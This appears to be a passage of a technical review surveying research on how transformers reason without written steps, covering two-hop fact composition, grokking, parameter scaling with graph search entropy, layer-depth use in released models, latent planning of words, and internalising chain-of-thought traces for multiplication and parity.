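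Balesni and colleagues first published this work as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. In a later, retitled version, they conclude that language models are clearly capable of two-hop reasoning without written steps. They warn that an artificial training setup can hide an ability, just as memorised answers can create the appearance of one.

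They found the success with one pre-trained fact surprising and left it unexplained. It fits the pattern in the small networks, where a fact never combined with others in training could be used in the first hop but not in the second. Pre-training probably exposed Llama to Scala's creator in many contexts, including some that required the fact as a second step, whereas Hay's birthplace was new. Pairing a pre-trained first fact with a new second one would test this explanation.

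The ordered layers may also have failed because the location of the facts is only part of the problem. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent Hay one way when it outputs the name and another way when it uses the name to look up another fact. Zhang and colleagues later found something similar in their network.

The training data may not have favoured a general method either. Each demonstrated pair consisted of two single facts and one two-hop question, a ratio of 0.5 two-hop questions per fact, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' run. By Wang and colleagues' way of counting, memorising the answers to the 450 two-hop questions means storing 450 additional items. The general solution needs a second copy of the 450 second-hop facts, so it would save no storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low, and that nobody knows what it is in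 real pre-training data.

### Whether the circuit works for new knowledge

People who have learned to combine facts can usually do so immediately with a newly learned fact. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokked networks can too in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They took networks with shared layers, which can learn to use reserved facts in either hop, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts. The data also included 8,000 old facts and two-hop questions about them, but no two-hop questions about the new facts.

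The network could use new facts in the first hop almost immediately, but it failed to use them in the second, even though it had found the correct bridge entity. To use them there, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples combining the new facts with others. Sharing layers therefore allows one copy of a fact to serve both hops, but the network still has to learn to use each fact in both.

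He and colleagues also asked whether the long training itself contributes anything. One network took about a million steps to grok. They trained another with added questions that used the reserved facts in both positions, and it reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. It computed the bridge entity in its middle layers whenever it answered correctly, and it handled new facts just as well. They think the network forms the circuit early, for facts with plenty of two-hop examples, and that grokking slowly brings the other facts into this circuit rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

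A third network received additional questions only for reserved facts in the second hop. Its accuracy rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens didn't detect the bridge entity in the middle layers when the network answered correctly. The bridge entity may still have been present, since Ye and colleagues trained a network that came to represent bridge entities in a form that could no longer be decoded. But the third network also failed to combine new facts with old ones after fine-tuning, which is better evidence that it had learned something narrower.

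*Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which He and colleagues cite, used data augmentation to produce grokking on real-world multi-hop questions. Given the result from He and colleagues' third network, a late rise in accuracy is not enough to establish that augmentation has produced a reusable circuit. Zhang and colleagues used shared layers instead of additional questions, and tested them on natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real-world facts. Their GPT-style model answered 79% correctly when only the second fact was reserved and 66% when both were, compared with 97% and 84% on invented facts.

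## How internal computation changes with model size

Zhang and colleagues' models could combine real-world facts, but their experiments don't show how large a model must be to reason about a given body of facts. Researchers have estimated this by training networks of many sizes on graphs of facts. They have mostly examined released language models to find out what larger models do with their extra layers.

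### The smallest model that is enough

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, looked for the smallest model that can reach the best possible result on a given graph. (This is a different team from the one that ran the grokking experiments.) Each graph is a set of facts, and each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as (Ann, mother of, Ben). The team generated the graphs from hidden rules. If Ann is the mother of Ben and Ben is the father of Cleo, a rule could add the fact that Ann is Cleo's grandmother.

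They left some of these deducible facts out of the training data, then had the model pick the missing entity from ten options. The rules never appeared in the training data, so the model could only infer them from the facts. In the main experiments, they replaced all the names with random numbers, so each fact became a string like "1254 22 765".

The models had between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, test loss on the missing facts (which is lower when a model gives the right answers more probability) fell as models grew and then rose again, because the largest models had overfitted the training facts.

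Wang and colleagues therefore judged each model by its best result at any point in training. By this measure, all models above a certain size can reach about the same test loss, though larger ones reach it in fewer training steps.

Changing the graph changed both the size a model needed and the accuracy it could reach, and the two didn't always move together.

| Change to the graph | Smallest sufficient model | Accuracy on missing facts |
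|---|---|---|
| More training facts | larger | higher |
| More types of relation | larger | higher |
| More entities | larger | generally lower |
| More rules | about the same | affected |
| More deducible facts for each basic one | larger, then level | higher, then level |

To predict the necessary size, Wang and colleagues use a quantity they call graph search entropy. It measures how unpredictable a random walk through the graph is:

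$H(G) = N_e \, (\log_2 \lambda + H^r(G))$.

Here $N_e$ is the number of entities and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of which entities link to which. The number of routes with $n$ steps grows roughly as $\lambda^n$, so $\lambda$ is in effect the number of ways to continue from a typical entity. The other term is the uncertainty about which type of relation the next step follows:

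$H^r(G) = -\sum_i \rho_i \sum_r q_i(r) \log_2 q_i(r)$,

where $\rho_i$ is the share of time the walk spends at entity $i$, and $q_i(r)$ is the chance that its next step from there follows relation $r$.

Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each linked to four others, two through each of two relations. The walk always has four equally likely ways to continue, so $\lambda = 4$ and $\log_2 \lambda = 2$ bits. The two relations are equally likely, which adds 1 bit. The graph search entropy is 10,000 × (2 + 1) = 30,000 bits. With eight links per entity, still split evenly between the relations, the entropy rises to 10,000 × (3 + 1) = 40,000 bits.

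Across the synthetic graphs, the smallest sufficient model grew by about 124 parameters for each additional bit. The denser graph in the example would therefore need about 1.24 million more parameters. A straight line accounted for 85% of the variation in model size ($R^2 = 0.85$). Wang and colleagues checked the line against one real knowledge graph, FB15K-237, which has 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. The predicted size was close to the observed size, which is encouraging, although a single graph is limited evidence.

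One bit per 124 parameters is about 0.008 bits per parameter. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They think the gap exists partly because reasoning is harder than memorising and partly because the two studies measure information differently. The difference in measurement could be large. In the example above, knowing which entity the walk reaches also reveals which relation it followed, so adding the two terms counts some information twice. Graph search entropy is a useful index of a graph's complexity, but the 0.008 figure doesn't directly measure how inefficient reasoning is.

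The right side of the U-shaped curve may also depend on how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues trained without weight decay, although weight decay made generalisation come earlier in the grokking experiments. They also compared most models after 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through 100,000 facts. Grokking can take far longer, so the larger models might have recovered with more training.

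The scaling law describes how much capacity a model needs, not what the model computes. Wang and colleagues prove that the necessary size grows in proportion to graph search entropy, under assumptions that include random names for the entities. But part of their proof uses a one-layer transformer that stores a compressed set of likely answers for each entity and looks them up. This network doesn't follow a chain of facts, so the law could hold whether or not a model has an internal reasoning procedure. Wang and colleagues also trained their models only on facts, without reasoning traces, and they caution that their results don't directly apply to language models trained on ordinary text.

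### Depth at a fixed number of parameters

Comparing Wang and colleagues' models doesn't separate the effects of width and depth. For example, their model with 5.3 million parameters has eight layers, while the one with 10.5 million has four. In an earlier study, *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues held the number of parameters constant within each of three size classes (41, 134 and 374 million). When they added layers, they made the feedforward step in each layer smaller to compensate and kept the hidden state the same size.

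Every model was trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned on four tasks that require combining familiar elements in new ways. In one task, the model translates sentences into logical formulas. A test sentence might use "hedgehog" as its object when the fine-tuning data used it only as a subject.

Deeper models generally did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. On three of the four tasks, accuracy levelled off after two to six layers, at about the same depth in all three size classes. In the experiments on synthetic mathematics, most of the gain from depth also came from the early layers, though it took a few more of them.

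Depth seems to improve generalisation directly, not just by making models better at predicting ordinary text. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each deeper model from the point in its training when it predicted text only as well as a shallower one, and the deeper models still generalised better.

Greater depth helped mainly with familiar words in new positions. When the test sentences had new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in the fine-tuning data, even the deepest of the largest models failed systematically. A general procedure for interpreting sentences would have handled these structures too.

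### What later layers do in language models

Released language models have many more layers than Petty and colleagues found useful. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines what the extra layers do in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. Petty and colleagues found that depth helps models combine familiar elements in new ways, up to a point, but the paper cites them as finding that it doesn't help.

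Their main method is to skip one layer, passing the hidden state on unchanged, and measure how this affects what each later layer adds. If layer $l$ normally adds $\Delta_l$ and adds $\bar\Delta_l$ after the skip, the effect is

$\|\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\| \, / \, \|\Delta_l\|$.

A large effect means that layer $l$ depends on what the skipped layer did. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect at any position in any prompt, to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. But their main results come from just ten school mathematics problems, taken from the GSM8K dataset.

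When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, it strongly affected later layers, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, even though it changed the model's next-token prediction about as much. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier positions in the text, predictions at later positions barely changed. They infer that the first half gathers and combines information, while layers in the second half adjust the next token's probabilities mostly independently.

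Other Llama models and two smaller Qwen 3 models showed a similar pattern. But in Qwen 3 32B, the early layers mostly worked independently, and the model combined information from earlier tokens only from around layer 40 onward.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model reasons in sequence within a forward pass, problems with more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters:

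$d = \dfrac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$,

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$. In a four-layer model whose layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, it is 3.

The experiment used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score did not increase with difficulty or number of hops, but 20 examples per group could be too few to detect a small increase.

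They also replaced a token's hidden state at a given layer with an uninformative average. If a model solved an arithmetic problem step by step within its layers, it would use the numbers for the last operation in later layers than the numbers for the first. But in Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and then stopped mattering.

Csordás and colleagues think some transformers do use deeper layers for later steps of a problem. They saw this in 244-million-parameter models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic problems. The effect was stronger when the models didn't have to predict the text of the question, perhaps because predicting an arbitrary question takes up capacity. The evidence comes from only four examples, which they inspected by hand.

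Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems seemed to greatly change the overall measurements, but in individual problems it mainly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. The fixed pattern in released models may therefore come from how they were trained rather than the transformer architecture.

### Comparing layers across models

In a third experiment, Csordás and colleagues asked whether a deeper model does anything a shallower one doesn't. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's.

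Csordás and colleagues found that each layer of the larger model best matched the layer at the same relative position in the smaller model, so the middle layers of the two models matched each other. If the larger model used its last 20 layers for new kinds of computation, no layer in the smaller model should predict those layers well. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers and takes smaller steps.

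This is the weakest part of the argument. The comparison includes only one pair of models, and the larger one is also wider. The prediction error is measured over the whole hidden state, most of which presumably encodes the meaning of the text and likely next words. The intermediate result of a calculation might take up only a small part of that state, so a linear map could predict the state fairly well and still miss the result.

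*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to more sizes and to models trained on reasoning traces. One of their measures, which they call the effective depth, is the layer where the network switches from mostly removing information from the hidden state to mostly strengthening what is already there. The table gives the effective depth on GSM8K problems, and its last column is for versions of the base models that DeepSeek trained on long traces from its reasoning model R1.

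| Parameters | Layers | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Trained on long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 11 | 20 | 16 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 46 | 42 |

The switch usually comes about two thirds of the way through a model's layers, so it comes at a later layer in deeper models. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters have the same number of layers, and the switch comes no later in the larger one. Training on long traces doesn't move it later either. Hu and colleagues infer that such training improves reasoning by helping the model work through longer texts rather than by deepening the computation for each token.

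They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. By another of these measures, the effective depth of the smallest trace-trained model is layer 1 on GSM8K, but layers 20 and 24 on two other sets of problems. More importantly, effective depth indicates where a change happens, not what the layers before it compute. A model trained on traces could learn a new procedure within the same 30 layers without changing its effective depth.

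### Choosing a word before its article

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied whether larger models plan ahead more, but did not measure how many layers the models use. They define latent planning as having an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write text beforehand that suits the word (backward planning).

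To write "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before "accountant". If it chooses the article correctly, it may already have chosen the noun. The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" needs no backward planning. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models were good at choosing "a", which is much more common than "an". The two smallest never chose "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose it, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

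They also used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Small models usually chose "are" even when only one dog remained. These models could do the arithmetic, because they wrote the right number when given the verb, even if the verb was wrong, as in "there are 1 dog". But they didn't use the number to choose the verb.

### Testing the planned word

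Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the planned words inside the models. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the output of one MLP using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Having few active features at once makes each one more likely to represent a single concept. They looked for features that represented the planned word and were active just before the article.

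Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying the features by five in cases the models had got wrong sharply raised the probability of "an", while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which suggests that the models write "a" by default and use the planned word mainly to switch to "an".

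A planning feature like the one for "accountant" acts partly through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. They would not have weakened if the "accountant" feature only raised the probability of "an" directly, by resembling the model's output vector for that word.

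Multiplying the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, even though these models often chose the wrong article. They had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. The mechanism therefore exists in models too small to use it reliably, and larger models activate it more consistently.

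The models' planning ability is not general, however. In a Spanish version of the task, where the model chooses between "el" and "la", even the larger models had few planning features. They never got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen say that the models don't use one circuit for all planning tasks and seem to learn planning task by task. Of the four signs of an internal reasoning procedure, the tests on articles and verbs give good evidence of causal use, but not of parts shared across tasks.

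### Planning a whole line

An article comes only one word before its noun, so Hanna and Ameisen tested longer plans by having the models complete rhyming couplets. Anthropic had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku on this task. A model that plans would choose a rhyme at the start of the second line and write the line to fit it.

The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it mostly didn't need a plan for the whole line. Features marking that a line was about to end caused the model to retrieve the sound it needed from the end of the first line.

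The experimenters then replaced the features for the original rhyme with features for a different one. In the larger models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the line often changed too, but this didn't show that the model had adapted it to the new rhyme.

To test whether the changed line led up to the new rhyme better than the original did, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and had the model complete it, while still steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so backward planning was weak or absent.

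The larger models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active a few words before the model wrote it. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models continued children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word, such as "in the night". This happened more often in larger models, but it was still uncommon and depended on how strongly they activated the feature.

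They suggest that models learn planning late because it is demanding and ordinary training does little to encourage it. During pre-training, the model always receives the correct previous word. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text might create more pressure to plan, but they didn't test this.

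### Which results actually conflict

The planning results are consistent with the idea that deeper models spread out the same computation. Choosing "an" for "accountant" takes only a few steps, and a model could become more reliable at those steps without using a larger share of its layers. Larger Qwen models also tend to be wider, which could help them represent more possible words at once. Hanna and Ameisen compared whole models, so their results can't show whether width, depth or training produced the improvement.

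The scaling law is also compatible with this improvement. Wang and colleagues' models stopped benefiting from size once they were large enough for a fixed graph. A language model learns from vastly more varied text, so a small one may be well below the size needed for that text and could keep gaining new abilities as it grows. Saparov and colleagues' wider networks did not make graph search easier, but those networks already had enough capacity.

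*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the claim that models use the same depth for easy and hard problems. It tests the claim with short family stories. In an easy one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. The model always has to answer with a single token, without writing any steps first.

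Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the right answers began to appear at the same layer for short and long stories, but these models did poorly overall. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

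They also changed one relation word in a story, then patched its original hidden state back in at different layers. If patching at a given layer restores the original answer, the information hasn't yet moved elsewhere. These tests used at most 30 stories per setting. In longer stories, the models generally started moving this information earlier and spread the process over more layers.

The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues arises partly because the two teams measured different things. Their depth score covers many tokens in an answer, often including ones that may be easy to predict however hard the question is. It also measures a layer's effect on later tokens, so it can miss a calculation that determines only the next token. A difficult competition problem may need a longer written solution without needing more computation per token. The family stories avoid these issues, but they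 involve only one type of reasoning.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that their importance depends on the task, the measure and the model, which is another reason to expect conflicting results. Early layers mattered most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to given text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating answers. A test based on the probability of given text could therefore make the deeper layers look less useful than they are.

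The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories and found clearer signs that the models used more layers for longer chains, especially when the training didn't try to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues saw only marginal changes when they fine-tuned Llama on arithmetic. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so it is still unclear whether fine-tuning can teach a large pretrained model to use its layers for longer chains of reasoning.

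## What training on traces does to answers given without them

Curth and colleagues used family stories to fine-tune models to answer immediately. Developers more often train models on written solutions, and this training may or may not improve a model's answers when it writes nothing first.

A trace can help a model in two ways. During training, it shows which intermediate results lead to the answer. When the model later writes its own trace to solve a problem, the trace stores intermediate results in the text, where the next forward pass can use them. If the model answers immediately, only the benefit from training can remain. An experimenter could measure this benefit by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with traces and one with answers alone, and comparing their immediate answers. None of the experiments below has exactly this design, but some come close.

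### The same questions with and without traces

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of 12-layer transformers on facts about 1,000 invented entities. One model in each pair learned to output only the answer, and the other learned to write the intermediate results first. Asked who is tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe, the second model would write their heights (65, 72 and 68) and then "Bob".

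Both models trained on all the single facts, but their multi-step training questions involved only 90% of the entities, and the test questions involved only the remaining 10%. The table shows accuracy on the test questions after long training with 12.6 multi-step training questions per fact.

| Task | Answers only (%) | Trace, then answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three values | 91 | 96 |
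| Sort three entities (partial credit) | 18 | 92 |
| Sort four entities (partial credit) | 4 | 83 |
| Follow two hops | 0 | 100 |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 |
| Find the entity that meets three conditions | 0 | 7 |

The answer-only model failed on two-hop questions the same way Wang and colleagues' network did when both facts came from the reserve. The trace-trained model solved these questions within 3,000 training steps. Writing the bridge entity probably removes the need for a second copy of each fact, because the name enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer and the model can look up the second fact in the usual place.

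Traces also sped up learning. Pengmei and colleagues fitted the accuracy after $t$ training steps with the curve

$\text{Acc}(t) = \dfrac{L}{1 + \exp(-k(\log_{10} t - \log_{10} t_0))}$,

where $L$ is the final accuracy, $t_0$ the step at which the model reaches half of it, and $k$ the steepness. For the highest of three values, with 3.6 training questions per fact, $t_0$ was about 16,000 steps with traces and 120,000 without. Some of the other fits extrapolate too far to be taken literally. Training stopped at 200,000 steps, but one fitted midpoint is at 280,000, and one fitted final accuracy is 105%.

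Pengmei and colleagues compare a trace to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering the energy barrier. This is only an analogy, since they didn't measure separate barriers for learning the trace and learning the answer. The advantage of training on traces doesn't seem to come from extra computation. Examples with traces are longer and take more computation to process, but the trace-trained models were still far more efficient on sorting for the same amount of training computation.

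Traces didn't help much with finding the entity that meets several conditions, such as being 70 inches tall and 40 years old. In the simplest format, the model lists every entity that meets each condition, then names the one on all the lists. It wrote the lists correctly every time, even for entities reserved for testing, but then named the right entity only 1% of the time. The model had the intermediate results in the text but had not learned a general way to compare the lists.

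These experiments don't show whether training on traces improves answers given without them. The trace-trained models always generated traces during the tests, so their entire advantage could come from having that text as input.

### Whether the written steps cause the answer

Pengmei and colleagues also tested whether the models used their traces. They measured the share of solutions that had a correct answer but an incorrect trace. This share was near zero early in training, grew as the models began to answer correctly, and later fell back to about zero. They conclude that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the steps.

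The gap is weak evidence for this. If the model writes 66 for Alice's height instead of 65, it can compare the written numbers correctly and still get "Bob". The measure would count this as a correct answer with a wrong trace, even though the answer came from the trace. For sorting, the gap also reflects scoring, because a partly correct order earns partial credit as an answer but none as a full solution. A more direct test would be to change a number in the trace and check whether the answer changes to match.

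One experiment patched hidden states, one at a time, with states from runs in which one token of the question had been replaced. For two-hop questions, patching states in the middle and upper layers strongly affected the answer. For comparison and sorting, patching the answer-only models affected the answer mainly in the first seven layers, while no single state had a clear effect in the trace-trained models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the trace-trained models used their traces on these two tasks.

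Probes suggest that the layers have less to compute once the trace is in the text. In the answer-only comparison model, the answer became gradually more readable across the layers and was clearest near the last one. In the trace-trained model, probes could read the answer at every layer, which Pengmei and colleagues attribute to the trace already being in the text. This result does not show how well the layers would do without the trace.

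### Removing the steps in stages

Researchers can also gradually shorten the traces during training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call this stepwise internalisation. They first train the model to write a full trace and an answer. They then remove tokens from the start of the trace, continue training, and repeat this until only the question and answer remain.

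Deng and colleagues write every number backwards, with the ones digit first. For 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, the trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4".

| Stage | Question | Trace in the training data | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
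| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 3, for example, the model has to work out 48 internally, because it no longer writes it but still needs it for the sum. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the trace, then after the removal of $s$ tokens the training loss is

$-\log P(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$.

For multiplication, Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

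| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full trace | Trained on answers only (%) | Steps removed in stages (%) | Writes the full trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 74 | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 | 148 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 9 | 246 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

On nine-digit numbers, the model that wrote no trace was about 11 times as fast as the one that wrote its steps. On 11-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to zero when all the steps were removed. When only some were removed, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with a full trace.

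Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens partly because many of the calculations in a multiplication don't depend on each other. For instance, the model can compute the product of the first two digits and the product of the last two at the same time. The answer also partly serves as a trace, because writing it gives the model extra passes. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers gives up to 18 digits, and the model writes them one by one starting from the ones digit, so each pass can read the digits already written.

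This matters less for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the answer is typically two tokens long. The method closed only part of the gap on these problems.

| Model | Trained on answers only (%) | Steps removed in stages (%) | Writes the full trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38 | 51 | 68 |

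Larger models gave more correct immediate answers, but the gain from removing steps in stages didn't grow with size. The gain was 17 and 18 points for the two GPT-2 models, 3 for Phi-3 and 13 for Mistral. The models differ in their pre-training data and in how many such problems they could already solve, so these four results don't reveal a trend.

An earlier method trained one model to reproduce information from the hidden states of another that wrote out its steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that this improved immediate answers, but that written traces still worked much better. According to Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small trained this way got 97% of four-digit multiplications right, but only 10% of five-digit ones.

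### Why the skill doesn't transfer by itself

In Deng and colleagues' training runs, practice with a trace clearly wasn't enough to teach a model to answer without one. They report that the loss jumped whenever they removed more tokens from the trace, even if the model had fitted the previous stage perfectly. In a successful run on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy dropped to zero at one point before it recovered. So a model could multiply well with most of a trace and still need more training to do without a few more tokens. Some of the difficulty may come from the unfamiliar format.

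Training failed when the experimenters removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight, and it worked much less well when they removed tokens from the end of the trace first. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last steps are harder to internalise because they depend on the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions between the end of the trace and the answer in which to compute these last steps. It can spread the work for the first steps across the positions of the question.

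Two other measures made training more stable. The experimenters reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, after each removal, because its running estimates came from the previous version of the task. They also removed one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the model had already trained on some examples of the next stage. Even so, of two runs on nine-digit numbers with identical settings, one solved the task and the other failed.

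### What the network computes after the steps are gone

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained this way to multiply four-digit numbers. It had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights, so it had learned no arithmetic beforehand. After 13 passes through 80,800 examples, it got every test problem right. The same network trained on answers alone got about 1% right, even on its training problems, and was no better after 60 passes, so a lack of training time doesn't explain the difference.

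To get each digit of a product, a network needs several digit products and a carry. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the ones place, the running sum for place $k$ is

$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$,

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous place. The last digit of $\hat c_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the ones place gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens place gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds place gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which completes 408.

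The network's attention patterns fit this method. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at the current position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, these are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with the products that determine the carry. The network spreads the first layer's work across positions in the text, so it can prepare many products in parallel before it uses them.

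A probe could read the running sum much more accurately from this network than from the one trained on answers alone. Bai and colleagues also changed single digits in the question and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the changes matched the dependencies in the formula. In the other network, the scores for the middle answer digits did not respond to some of the question digits they depend on. Bai and colleagues did not patch the stored products, so their evidence that the network uses them is less direct than Brinkmann and colleagues' evidence for backward search. The test problems were the same length as the training problems.

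The answer-only network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that it got stuck in a solution that ignores the dependencies needed for those digits. They tested this by adding a second training goal, which was to make the running sum recoverable by a linear readout from two attention heads in the second layer. With this goal, the same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on any traces.

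Traces are therefore not the only way to guide a network towards a useful internal computation. The extra goal supplied the correct intermediate results, as a trace would, but the network never had to write them down. Such a goal doesn't always work, however. Balesni and colleagues' reward for the bridge entity didn't help on new questions.

A network with 12 layers and eight heads also got only about 1% right when Bai and colleagues trained it on answers alone, so they say that scaling doesn't help. This doesn't hold for all training data. Deng and colleagues got 29% right with GPT-2 Small, which was pretrained and had ten times as many examples. They also cite results for MathGLM, a family of models trained without traces on both easier and harder arithmetic.

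| MathGLM, immediate answers | 4-digit numbers (%) | 5-digit numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 80 | 56 |
| 500 million | 90 | 60 |
| 2 billion | 95 | 90 |

When the training data mixed easier problems with harder ones, larger models did learn more of the task. The easier problems may have guided training much as traces did in the other experiments. Such a mixture can also help small models. Another team, cited by Deng and colleagues, used one to teach GPT-2 Small to multiply 14-digit numbers.

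### A proof for parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that removing steps in stages can work. (A different team proved the earlier result about learning from traces.) Their task is a form of parity. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The same $k$ positions count for every input, but the network isn't told which.

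This is very hard to learn from answers alone. Even if all the numbers but one are known, the last one still determines whether the product is +1 or −1, so a partly correct guess about which numbers count gives no useful signal. An earlier theorem shows that, when $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, training with gradients of limited precision does barely better than guessing unless it uses an impractical number of examples or steps.

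A trace breaks the product into pairs. With $k = 4$ and hidden numbers $b_1, b_3, b_5$ and $b_6$, it could give $b_1b_3$ and $b_5b_6$, then their product. Each line combines only two values, so the network gets useful feedback on every pair it has to find.

The values form a tree, with pairs of inputs at the bottom and the answer at the top. For $k = 16$, there are 14 intermediate values. Deng and colleagues' method would remove them one at a time, but Huang and colleagues remove a whole level of the tree at once.

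| Stage | Intermediate values still in the trace | What the network must now compute internally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | nothing beyond each written line |
| 2 | 6 | products of 2 inputs |
| 3 | 2 | products of up to 4 inputs |
| 4 | 0 | products of up to 8 inputs, then the answer |

This takes $\log_2 k$ stages, compared with $k - 1$ when the values disappear one by one. With $k = 1{,}024$, that is 10 stages instead of 1,023. Large steps are possible because the values in one level don't depend on each other, so a single layer can learn to compute them all in parallel.

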